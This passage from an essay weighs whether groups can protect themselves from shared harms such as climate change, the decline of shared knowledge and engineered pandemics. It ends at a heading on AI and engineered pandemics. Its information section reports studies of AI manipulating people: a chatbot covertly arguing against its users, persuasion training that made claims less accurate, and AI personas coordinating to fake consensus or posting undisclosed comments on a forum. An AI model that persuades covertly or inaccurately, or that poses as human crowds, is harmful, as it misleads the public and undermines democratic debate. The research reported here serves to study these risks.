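Suppose each tonne of emissions does 1 unit of harm to each of ten equal groups. A group that charges itself a price p per tonne cuts p tonnes at a total cost of p²/2. A group acting alone charges 1. Members of a coalition count the harm to all members, so in a coalition of four, each would charge 4 and cut 4 tonnes at a cost of 8. Together they would cut 16 tonnes, which is worth 16 to each member, for a net gain of 8 each.

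If one member leaves, the other three still take one another's interests into account, so they charge 3 each and cut 9 tonnes in all. The leaver goes back to cutting 1 tonne, at a cost of 0.5. It gains 10 from the ten tonnes avoided and nets 9.5, more than the 8 it netted as a member. The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of members, leaving out groups that were never members, whose cuts do not change.

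| Members of the coalition | Net gain from staying | Net gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A coalition of two is stable, a coalition of three may or may not hold, and anything larger breaks up. Everyone would be far better off in a coalition of all ten than acting alone (50 each, against 9.5), but it is also the coalition a member gains most by leaving. Nordhaus reports the same limit of two or three members, however many countries there are and whatever the cost of carbon. Ten identical countries end up in five pairs, each charging twice the carbon price a country would charge alone, which is a fifth of the efficient price. A hundred countries in fifty pairs would charge only 2 percent of the efficient price.

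His remedy is a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a flat tariff on all imports from non-members. In his example, the target price is $25 a tonne, and the United States is deciding whether to join the other rich countries in the club. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 percent tariff, staying out would cost it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining would bring in $36.7 billion because it could also tax imports from the remaining non-members. Overall, joining would then leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

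Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of target price and tariff in a model of 15 regions. With no tariff, no region joined. For a target of $25, a 3 percent tariff was enough to capture all the available gains, and for $50, a tariff of about 5 percent captured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff, since cutting emissions cost them more than the penalty.

The tariff has to cover all imports to work this way. A duty on the carbon content of goods misses most emissions, though it sounds fairer. American coal plants, for instance, make electricity that is hardly ever exported. The European Union's levy on carbon-heavy imports such as steel and cement is a duty of this weaker kind.

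One weakness of the scheme is that its model assumes countries will not retaliate against the tariff. Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to forbid retaliation, but a country that objects to the tariff could object to the amendment. The club also would not stop warming, because a stable temperature requires net zero emissions. Even with every region taking part, a $50 carbon price cuts emissions by 36 percent and a $100 price by 72 percent. Nordhaus thinks deeper cuts require better technology.

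Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, looks for a climate club that a few powerful countries could run. The leaders charge a high carbon price and threaten tariffs against anyone who charges less than a set fraction of it. This gives each leader a further reason to raise its own price, because doing so raises everyone else's. In the main result, the United States and the European Union lead, charging 60 percent of the global social cost of carbon, and other countries charge 43 percent of the leaders' price. Global emissions cuts reach 32 percent of the efficient level, compared with 7 percent without coordination and 9 percent under an ordinary club of the same two leaders. If the leaders will not cooperate with each other, perhaps because one is too big to punish, the tiered club achieves 16 percent. Iverson also cites Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, who estimate that a club with China as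 a third core member could support 68 percent.

These results come from models, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 still relies on voluntary pledges. In the models, the pressure on other groups comes from large economies' ability to withhold their markets. A share of resources therefore does give a group influence over the climate, but the group exercises it by coercing others. AI might weaken that influence, because a group whose machines made nearly everything it needed at home would have little to fear from a 4 percent tariff.

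### What AI does to emissions

Running AI takes electricity, most visibly in the data centres that house the computers. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while total electricity demand rose by 3 percent. Use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

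The International Energy Agency projects in its latest outlook that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, twice as much as now. According to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026), natural gas will supply about 60 percent of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal will supply nearly half in China, and renewables will supply about 70 percent in the European Union. The forecast comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), so different policies would change it.

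Forecasts of data-centre emissions have been rising. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported that in April 2025 the agency put these emissions at 180 million tonnes a year and expected 300 million by 2035. A 70 percent rise from 180 million by 2030 would pass 300 million five years earlier than the agency expected, and the starting point is probably higher by now.

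Even so, chatbots' electricity use is a small part of the climate problem. Emissions of 300 million tonnes a year are 0.7 percent of the world's total, and 25 years at that rate would cause about 0.003°C of warming. In a faster-growing case presented by the IEA (2025), emissions reach 500 million tonnes in 2035, or 1.5 percent of emissions from energy. 25 years at that level would cause about 0.006°C of warming.

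AI can also save energy, for example by running factories, buildings and power grids more efficiently. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that existing applications could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of emissions in 2035 if people adopted them widely, three to four times what data centres would emit. Twenty-five years of that would avoid about 0.016°C of warming. These tools cut fuel bills, so owners have a selfish reason to adopt them, but the energy industry has been slow to do so. IEA slides point to missing policies and patchy digital infrastructure. Some of the saving would also be lost. For example, the IEA warns that people may abandon buses and trains if self-driving cars become cheap and pleasant.

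Faster economic growth could matter far more than either of these. If fossil emissions stay at 38.2 billion tonnes a year, they will add about 0.43°C of warming over 25 years. If an AI-driven boom made them grow by 7 percent a year, they would total about 2,400 billion tonnes over the same period and add about 1.1°C. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the same boom could make clean energy cheap much sooner. Which effect is larger depends on the choices of billions of buyers and hundreds of governments, and a group that keeps a tenth of the world's resources throughout the boom has little influence over those choices.

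### Heat from a much larger economy

Even clean energy would warm the Earth if people used enough of it. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it powers a car, a computer or a kettle. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. Spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, that is about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is too little to matter for the global temperature.

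A hundred times the world's current energy use would be 2,000 terawatts, or about 3.9 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the CO2 in the atmosphere also adds roughly 3.9 watts per square metre, and the IPCC's best estimate is that this eventually warms the world by about 3°C. An economy using that much energy from nuclear fission or fusion could therefore cause about the same warming through waste heat, without emitting any CO2.

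At around 2.3 percent a year, roughly the historical growth rate, energy use takes two centuries to rise a hundredfold. At 10 percent it takes 48 years, and at 30 percent under 18. Waste heat, which most climate policy can safely ignore, belongs in a discussion of AI because AI could make energy use grow at these faster rates.

Solar power collected on the ground adds little heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, though dark panels on bright desert absorb some light that the sand would have reflected. But it needs a lot of land. A panel that turns a fifth of the sunlight into electricity yields perhaps 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so 2,000 terawatts would take 50 million square kilometres, a third of all land. Groups short of land would have good reason to build reactors instead. Solar power collected in space and beamed down would not avoid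 the heat, because that energy would otherwise have missed the Earth.

Like CO2, waste heat follows the sum rule. Each of ten equal groups would contribute about 0.4 watts per square metre and 0.3°C of warming, so a group that switched to solar would avoid only that 0.3°C. Waste heat radiates away to space, so if people cut their energy use, the extra warming would fade, quickly over land and more slowly in the oceans. Even a late agreement on waste heat would therefore undo most of the warming, whereas CO2 that had accumulated before an agreement would stay in the air for centuries.

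### Reflecting sunlight

One group can do too little to cut emissions, and it may also be able to do too much solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting some sunlight back to space. The best-studied method is to spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms a haze of tiny droplets. Volcanic eruptions are evidence that this works. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so.

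Cooling the planet with stratospheric aerosols looks cheap. In a 2018 study, Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a programme using purpose-built aircraft would cost an average of about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years. World output is over $100 trillion a year. A group with a tenth of that output could pay for the programme with about 0.02 percent of its income, and a group with a thousandth could pay with about 2 percent. In an economy ten times larger, a group with a ten-thousandth could also pay with about 2 percent.

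In a 2015 paper on governing geoengineering, the economist Martin Weitzman described a "free driver" problem. Anyone who wants more cooling can add it, and in his simple model nobody can take it away, so whoever wants the most cooling decides for everyone.

Suppose nine groups want to cool the world by 0.5°C and the tenth wants 1.5°C. The nine might stop at 0.5°C, but the tenth carries on to 1.5°C. If each group's loss is the square of the gap between what it wanted and what it got, each of the nine loses 1, and the total is 9. The best compromise, 0.6°C, would have reduced the total to 0.9. Having nine tenths of the world's resources doesn't help the nine in this model, because spending them on more spraying would only move the temperature further from what they want.

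Weitzman proposed a voting rule under which each increase in cooling needs the approval of a large enough majority. In his model, this leads to the efficient level of cooling if the size of the required majority reflects how much worse too much cooling is than too little. But somebody has to enforce the vote, and free driving is a problem because nobody needs permission to act.

In 2020, Anna Lou Abatayo, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment where people played countries that preferred different temperatures. The players cooled the planet too much, as Weitzman had predicted. In some games they could also warm it back up, as a real country might try to do by releasing a strong greenhouse gas. Those games turned out worse, with heavy losses and very unequal payoffs, because players spent money undoing one another's work.

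A cooling programme would need many flights to about 20 kilometres, year after year, and satellites would detect the haze. A great power that disliked the cooling could threaten sanctions or shoot down the planes. A small country therefore probably could not continue against determined opposition, and the free driver is more likely to be a large state, or a small one with a powerful friend. A state's share of resources still matters, then, because it affects military strength.

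Stopping a programme would be dangerous too. The droplets fall out of the air within a year or two, while the CO2 stays. If a group had been masking a degree of warming and stopped because it collapsed, lost a war or changed its mind, most of that degree would arrive within a decade or so, much faster than the original warming. Even a group that never wanted the cooling would therefore depend on whoever was supplying it. Dimming the sun also doesn't restore the old climate, because it changes rainfall and doesn't stop the CO2 from making the oceans more acidic.

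Little solar geoengineering has been done so far. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases balloons carrying amounts of sulphur dioxide far too small to affect the temperature, and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. After it launched balloons from Mexico without permission, the Mexican government said in 2023 that it would ban such experiments. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles, which it hopes to supply to governments. The British government's research agency ARIA committed about £57 million to a programme that includes small outdoor experiments. Tennessee and Florida have outlawed solar geoengineering.

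International rules are limited. Parties to the UN's biodiversity treaty adopted a non-binding moratorium in 2010, with an exception for small experiments, but the United States never joined that treaty. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, governments could not agree even to set up an expert group on the subject.

### What adaptation can buy

A group that cannot choose the temperature can still prepare for it by building sea walls, installing air conditioning, breeding hardier crops, storing water and moving people out of flood plains. These measures work even if nobody else takes them, and the group that pays for them gets most of the benefit, so a share of resources does secure protection. In Hwang and Tol's model, for example, the harm from infectious disease depends on income because richer countries can prevent it better. A wealthy group with high ground and good builders will fare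 far better in a warmer century than a poor one on a delta.

Protection from the sea, for example, depends on other people. The IPCC expects sea level rise to be within 20 percent of the global average along about two thirds of the world's coastline. By 2100, floods that used to come once a century will come at least once a year at more than half of the places with tide gauges. A group can pay for a sea wall, but everyone's emissions determine how high it must be. The group also has to keep paying, because the sea would take centuries or longer to start falling even if people removed more CO2 than they emitted.

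Food production is harder to protect from the climate. A country that loses its harvest can normally import grain from one that did not. The IPCC expects extreme weather to strike several crop-growing regions at once more often at 2°C of warming than at 1.5°C. When that happens, groups with a large share of resources can outbid the poor for the remaining grain, but they cannot buy grain that nobody has grown. Growing food indoors would avoid the weather but take considerable energy.

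Some things cannot be replaced once they are lost. No amount of money can keep a coral reef alive in water that is too hot for it, or reproduce a rainforest's wildlife inside a building.

Successful adaptation also weakens a group's own reason to cut emissions. If a group suffers a tenth of the damage from each tonne of emissions, and its walls and air conditioning halve that harm, its self-interested carbon price falls from 10 to 5 percent of the original social cost. The harm to everyone else has not changed, so the efficient price falls only to 95 percent. As the richest groups protect themselves better, they will spend less on stabilizing the climate that everyone else has to live in.

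## Shared knowledge and public debate

Information looks like an easier case for share preservation than climate, because a group can choose what it reads. How easy depends on what "a healthy information ecosystem" means. People use the phrase both for written knowledge that is open to everyone, such as encyclopedia articles and answers to programming questions, and for the state of other people's beliefs. Money can replace much of the first good but very little of the second.

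### What has changed since chatbots spread

The steepest fall is at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) uses counts from the site's database. New questions peaked at 207,204 a month in March 2014. Users asked 1.34 million questions in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 109,000 in 2025. The database omits deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete the old ones, so the real fall is probably a little steeper.

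Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI. The 2022 total was already 39 percent below the 2016 total, and newcomers had complained for years about hostile moderators. Still, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity fell by about 25 percent in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to it, and to mathematics forums, where it was less useful. Hostile moderators cannot easily explain such a sudden gap.

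Some of the missing questions were no great loss, because somebody had already answered them. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. In that study, questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,672 a month, after ChatGPT appeared. That gain cannot have lasted, since the whole site received fewer than 1,672 questions in July 2026.

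Wikipedia has lost readers, but far more slowly. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) cites a finding by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, that people viewed roughly 8 percent fewer pages than in the same months of 2024. The foundation noticed the drop only after improving its bot detection. *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* (Search Engine Journal, 2025) explains that bots designed to look human had inflated the earlier figures, so the foundation had to reclassify its traffic from March to August 2025. The foundation blames AI and social media, but a year-on-year drop cannot show how much each contributed.

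*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolates the effect of AI search summaries on visits to Wikipedia. Google began showing AI-written answers above its search results in the United States in May 2024, but Germany and France did not get them by default until 2025. The study follows about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, comparing the five months before the change with the eight months after it. Search visits fell by 15.7 percent for the English versions and 10.8 percent for the German ones. The English articles therefore got 5.45 percent fewer visits than if they had followed the German trend, and the same comparison with French gives 4.82 percent. The loss comes to about 100 million visits a month. Readers who were shown the AI answers must have cut back by more than these averages, because only about 40 percent of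 English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States.

Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer writers. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports the foundation's worry that volunteers and donations will dwindle. So far the evidence is thin. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) examines nearly 25 years of edits to English Wikipedia. Activity peaked around 2007, and a small core of editors has done a growing share of the work since. When ChatGPT came out, edits to pages about Wikipedia's own rules dropped by 22 percent relative to edits to articles, but the longer trend did not change. However, this comparison would miss any decline that AI caused equally in both kinds of editing.

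*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compares articles that resemble ChatGPT's output with articles that do not. Among articles no more than six months old, editing of the dissimilar ones increased after ChatGPT's launch, while editing of the similar ones barely changed. AI may therefore have held back growth in editing of the similar articles, a much milder effect than the one at Stack Overflow.

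AI also writes much of what is new on the web. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025. The share classed as mostly AI-written reached about half of new articles by late 2024, then levelled off. The detector wrongly flagged about 4 percent of human articles in Graphite's tests, and it may miss AI text that a person has edited. Most of these articles have few readers, and Graphite found that Google rarely ranked them highly. The shares are lower where there are editors. Creston Brooks and colleagues put the figure at about 5 percent of new English Wikipedia articles in August 2024, and Jenna Russell and colleagues at about 9 percent of new articles in American newspapers in 2025. English Wikipedia's editors voted to block AI-written content in March 2026, according to Reeves and colleagues.

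### Model collapse

Developers train language models on text from the web, so machine-written text ends up in the training data of later models. This can cause model collapse, a loss of quality and variety. Suppose a rare word makes up one in every thousand words of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency writes a thousand words. There is a 37 percent chance that the word does not appear. If it is missing, a second model trained only on that text will never learn it. Other rare words will vanish each time a new model is trained on the previous model's output.

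Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the idea famous with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole collection, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated this several times. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original human text in each generation's training data.

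*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) mainly argues that nobody trains models by throwing away the human text. It uses a simple statistical model to compare replacing the old data with adding to it. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations produce ten times the original error. If the data accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total and adds a hundredth as much error as the first. The total error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which comes to 1.55 times the original error after ten generations and never passes 1.65 times.

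Even a bounded error can limit a model. *Strong Model Collapse*, by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), shows that if even 1 percent of the training data is synthetic and of lower quality, adding more data in the same proportions can fail to improve the model. But developers filter their data, and the model output they train on includes material they have checked, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Models also improved enormously while machines came to write half of new web articles. Outright collapse therefore seems unlikely, though models might still become blander or fall behind on subjects that people no longer write about.

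A group with a tenth of the world's resources can use a fairly small part of them to protect itself from outright collapse. It can store a copy of the web as it was in 2022, which other people's behaviour will not spoil, but it cannot do the same for material that people have yet to write.

### A game in which AI use leaves everyone worse off

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) examines what happens if each person's use of AI makes AI slightly worse for everybody. In the paper's game, people meet in random pairs to produce something together, such as a report. Each person can do their part by hand, leave it to AI or do nothing.

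Working by hand lowers the worker's payoff by c_h and raises the payoff of each member of the pair by b/2. Using AI lowers the worker's payoff by a smaller amount, c_a, and raises each member's payoff by a/2. The quality of AI work is a = b − mx, where x is the fraction of the population using AI and m is how fast quality falls as use spreads. Doing nothing leaves both payoffs unchanged. People copy those with higher payoffs than their own.

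In an example with b = 4.5, c_h = 2, c_a = 1.5 and m = 2, a person's own work without AI is worth 2.25 to them and costs 2, so everyone works and each nets 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The first person to switch to AI saves 0.5 and loses almost nothing, and others follow. Once half the population has switched, a has fallen to 3.5, and an AI user gives up 0.5 of benefit to save 0.5 of cost, so nobody else gains by switching. Everyone then nets 2.25.

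Everyone is worse off because whoever uses AI bears only half the loss in quality, while the partner bears the other half and saves nothing. The average loss is x(c_h − c_a), which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Baumann and colleagues prove that this loss always occurs when three conditions hold: AI is cheaper than human work, people would have done the task without it, and the population settles into a stable mixture of human and AI work. The proof does not require quality to fall linearly.

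People in this game would do best if an eighth of them used AI, which would give an average of 2.53. Banning AI would therefore not be the best outcome either. Whenever quality falls in a straight line and people settle into a mixture of human and AI work, the best level of AI use is a quarter of the level they settle into.

AI raises welfare for tasks that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, such as transcribing meetings. AI can also help when quality falls slowly. If m is 0.4, everyone switches, saves 0.5 and loses 0.4. But habits can spread the harm from one kind of task to another. In an example where people must use the same method for two tasks, AI lowers welfare by 0.12 if they spend all their time on the task it harms. If they spend 56 percent of their time on the task it helps, the loss grows to 0.75, because they carry the habit over to the harmed task. If they could choose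 a separate method for each task, they would gain 0.40.

The result depends on m, which nobody has measured for real tasks. The evidence on model collapse suggests that m is usually small. Developers can also keep offering last year's model if this year's is worse, an option the game leaves out. The theorem is sound, but it may apply to few real tasks.

In the game, a group with a tenth of the population can also avoid the harm if its members work only with one another, and all by hand. Each member again nets 2.5, and none would gain by cheating. But the group has no effect on the quality of AI, which is the shared good, because people outside the group use more AI until half the whole population is using it, as before. Those outsiders end up with 2.22 each.

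### How people could stop learning

Shared knowledge could decline even if AI never got worse, because people with good advice have less reason to study. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, start from the fact that most decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor has to know how a disease works and what is wrong with this patient. Working through a hard case teaches the doctor both, and some of what the doctor learns about the disease reaches other doctors. If AI supplies a good answer about the patient, the doctor puts in less effort, and the profession learns less.

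Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate the facts they all need. It changes from one period to the next according to

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ².

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields. Σ² measures how fast changes in the world make old knowledge useless. The stock of general knowledge can never rise above 1/Σ², however hard people study.

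General knowledge makes it more worthwhile to learn about particulars, so people have less reason to study when the stock of general knowledge shrinks. Whether knowledge then collapses depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. When the stock, X, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X². If people's actual effort is proportional to X, halving the stock halves their effort but quarters the effort needed, and knowledge recovers. If their effort is proportional to X³, halving the stock cuts their effort to an eighth when a quarter is needed, and knowledge keeps falling. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, meaning that a 1 percent fall in the reward for extra effort cuts effort by 4 percent.

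That is a very strong response. If the reward halved, people would have to cut their effort to less than a sixteenth of its original level. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes summaries of the model for often leaving out this condition. Where people respond less strongly, AI shrinks the stock of knowledge but does not destroy it. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of professions with compulsory training, whose members must keep learning even when a machine can provide the answer.

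Two other assumptions make the model's results more pessimistic than necessary. The basic version assumes that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge, although AI already helps scientists design proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, where knowledge settles above zero. The model also replaces the whole population each period. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real generations overlap and argues that including older people who teach the young would change the stability results.

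The more believable result is that better AI advice can eventually do harm. Moderately accurate advice improves decisions by more than it reduces learning, but past some level of accuracy the lost learning outweighs the better decisions. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider limiting the accuracy of AI advice. Where knowledge has already fallen too low, they would first suspend the advice to let knowledge recover. A government seems unlikely to tell patients that their medical AI must make more mistakes for the good of future doctors. A single group that limited its own AI's accuracy would suffer all the harm from the worse advice and, if everyone pools what they learn, add only a little to shared knowledge.

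### What a group could keep for itself

A group could stop pooling with everyone else and keep its own archives, editors and data, which means a smaller I in the Acemoglu model. Suppose the whole world pools what it learns and keeps the stock of knowledge at half its ceiling. If a group with a tenth of the people pooled only its own contributions, its stock would settle at a fifth of the ceiling, provided its members studied as hard as before. But they would study less, because a smaller stock makes learning less rewarding.

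A real group would free ride rather than cut itself off like this, reading what everyone else publishes while keeping its own discoveries private. Smaller pools do have one advantage. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that AI systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve what people learn, while replacing them all with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

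Paying for an encyclopedia is easy by comparison. The Wikimedia Foundation spends less than $200 million a year. A group with a tenth of world output could hire 10,000 full-time editors at $100,000 each for $1 billion a year, or about 0.01 percent of its income. One good article on malaria is enough for everyone, so an encyclopedia is close to a best-shot good, and a single rich group could supply it to the world. The group would have more trouble replacing the hundreds of thousands of volunteers who each know something obscure, because no editor would think to commission an article on, for example, a rare bug that one programmer ran into.

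That knowledge still exists when the programmer asks a chatbot, but it is now in a private conversation that only the AI company can read. The AI company therefore holds part of what Stack Overflow lost. A group that owns a large AI company may end up knowing more than it did before, while everybody else loses access. A group's share of resources therefore affects what it knows more than it used to.

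Access to old text is hard to restrict. Stack Overflow's archive, for example, carries a licence that lets anyone copy it, and many people have. New text and fast bulk access are easier to sell. Wikimedia charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows down some of the programs that copy its pages, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). PPC Land reports that Reddit, a discussion site, took in $36 million from licensing its data in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. These payments may help to keep such sites running, but they go to the sites' owners, not to the unpaid people who write for them.

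### What other people believe

Suppose ten groups each cast a tenth of the votes in an election, and one group keeps its members perfectly informed. If propaganda sways 2 percent of the voters in the other nine, it changes 1.8 percent of all votes. To cancel that, the informed group would have to change the votes of 18 percent of its members, who were already well informed.

Epidemics are similar. Stopping measles outbreaks takes about 95 percent immunity. If the careful group vaccinates everyone while the other nine reach 80 percent, the overall rate is 82 percent. The vaccine protects most of the group's members, but not its newborn babies. In a bank run, depositors who know that the bank is sound can still lose money if others panic, and may be wise to withdraw their money too. In all these cases, other people's beliefs harm the group, and filtering the group's own news cannot help.

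AI makes it easier to change such beliefs. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more impressive because people may change a survey answer to be polite but are less likely to give away money for that reason.

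Persuading people without their noticing seems to be much harder. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, which is small but larger than the margin in some elections. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points. One reason may be that most people don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy, so the secret version had few chances to argue.

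Strategy-stealing does not solve the problem even if every group can buy an equally good persuader. The groups' efforts would cancel out in the contest for influence, but not in their effect on accuracy. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Special training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions by up to 27 percent. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. If ten groups all adopted these methods, each could keep the influence it had before while the public became worse informed.

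The same skill can spread the truth. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that used evidence to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A group with a tenth of the resources could pay for chatbots like this and offer them to everyone, but it could not make anyone use them.

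### Crowds of artificial people

People also judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it. Agreement among twenty strangers is good evidence if they made up their minds separately, but much weaker evidence if one program is writing for all of them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) warns that one operator could soon run thousands of artificial personas, each with its own memory and style, which could join real communities and fake a consensus.

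The technical parts of this already work. Gian Marco Orlando and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network in which some AI agents were assigned to promote a message. Telling those agents who their teammates were made them coordinate almost as closely as letting them discuss and vote on a plan. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum, and the moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them.

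There is less evidence that such crowds change many minds. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website linked to a Russian propaganda campaign before and after it began using AI to write its articles. The site's output more than doubled, and readers in a survey found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones. AI made the propagandists' work easier, but the study does not show how many people would have come across the articles in ordinary life, or whether anyone voted differently because of them.

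A group can keep artificial people out of its own forums by checking identities, but its members would lose some anonymity. The checks also don't protect the forums where everyone else forms their opinions.

### Labels and signatures

Labeling text as AI-written, the usual remedy, does not make it less convincing. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, which moved their opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The arguments worked about equally well whether they were attributed to an AI, attributed to a human expert or left unlabeled, even though most people believed the labels. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that labeling a headline AI-generated made people trust it less, whether it was true or false. Such labels identify a text's source, which is a poor guide to its accuracy.

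A provenance signature is a coded record that a camera or publisher attaches to an image to show where it came from and reveal later tampering. The main industry standard is Content Credentials. Many platforms remove or ignore the record. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight large platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign of it.

Signatures protect whoever uses them, because a newspaper can prove that a photograph is its own. They help the public spot fakes only if nearly everyone honest uses them. Suppose 10 out of 100 images are fake, and none of the fakes has a signature. If a tenth of the genuine images are signed, the chance that an unsigned image is fake rises only from 10 to 11 percent. If 95 percent of the genuine images are signed, it rises to 69 percent. A group with a tenth of the world's cameras can therefore prove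 which pictures are its own, but it can do little to help people judge the rest.

### The case that the danger is overstated

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. There was already far more false material online than anyone could read, so producing more would change little. People who want such material can already find it, and most people get their news from a few familiar outlets. Skilled propagandists could make convincing fakes long before AI, and there was little evidence that tailoring messages to each reader made them much more effective.

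Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly supports them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked at 78 political deepfakes from those elections and found that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The weak effect of covert persuasion in 2026 and the finding that Google seldom shows people machine-written articles also support them.

Their argument is weakest where people choose to ask an AI, because it assumes that false material has to compete for attention, and a chatbot already has its user's attention. The experiments with open persuasion do overstate what happens in daily life, because the researchers arranged the conversation. But people now ask chatbots political questions of their own accord, and a few companies decide how the most popular ones answer. Users could leave a chatbot that began to favour a candidate openly,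 but many might never notice if its answers were merely careless about evidence. A group that had chosen a better chatbot for its own members would still be bound by the election result.

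## A living world safe from engineered organisms

A contagious organism that escapes from one building could harm people everywhere, whereas changing the climate takes billions of polluters. Safety from engineered organisms is therefore the shared good most like Hirshleifer's dyke, where the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Nobody knows for certain how COVID-19 began, but it spread from one city to nearly every country within months. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic.

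### How separate risks add up

Suppose each of ten equal groups has a 1 percent chance every year of releasing a dangerous organism, by accident or on purpose, and these chances are independent. Everyone then faces a yearly risk of 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent, that at least one group will do so. A group that cuts its own chance to zero still faces a risk of 1 − 0.99^9, or about 8.6 percent. Over ten years, keeping its own chance at zero lowers the risk it faces from about 63 percent to 60 percent. The 1 percent is an illustration, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the real figure.

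When the risks are equal and small, the total is close to their sum, much as with emissions. The weakest link matters more when one group is far more careless than the rest. Suppose nine groups each have a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and the tenth has a risk of 5 percent, for a total of 5.9 percent. Eliminating the nine careful groups' risk would lower the total only to 5 percent, while making the tenth group as careful as the others would lower it to 1 percent. The nine would do better to spend their money on the tenth group's laboratories, if the tenth group allows it.

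A group's share of resources is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A group with a tenth of the world's emissions causes about a tenth of the warming, but a group with a ten-thousandth of the world's wealth may own the laboratory that accidentally releases an engineered organism. The number of groups capable of causing a release matters more. If each has a yearly risk of 0.01 percent, the chance of at least one release in a year is 9.5 percent with a thousand groups and 63 percent with ten thousand. Cheaper technology could therefore make everyone much less safe by making more groups capable of a release, even if no group's share of resources changes.

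### AI and engineered pandemics

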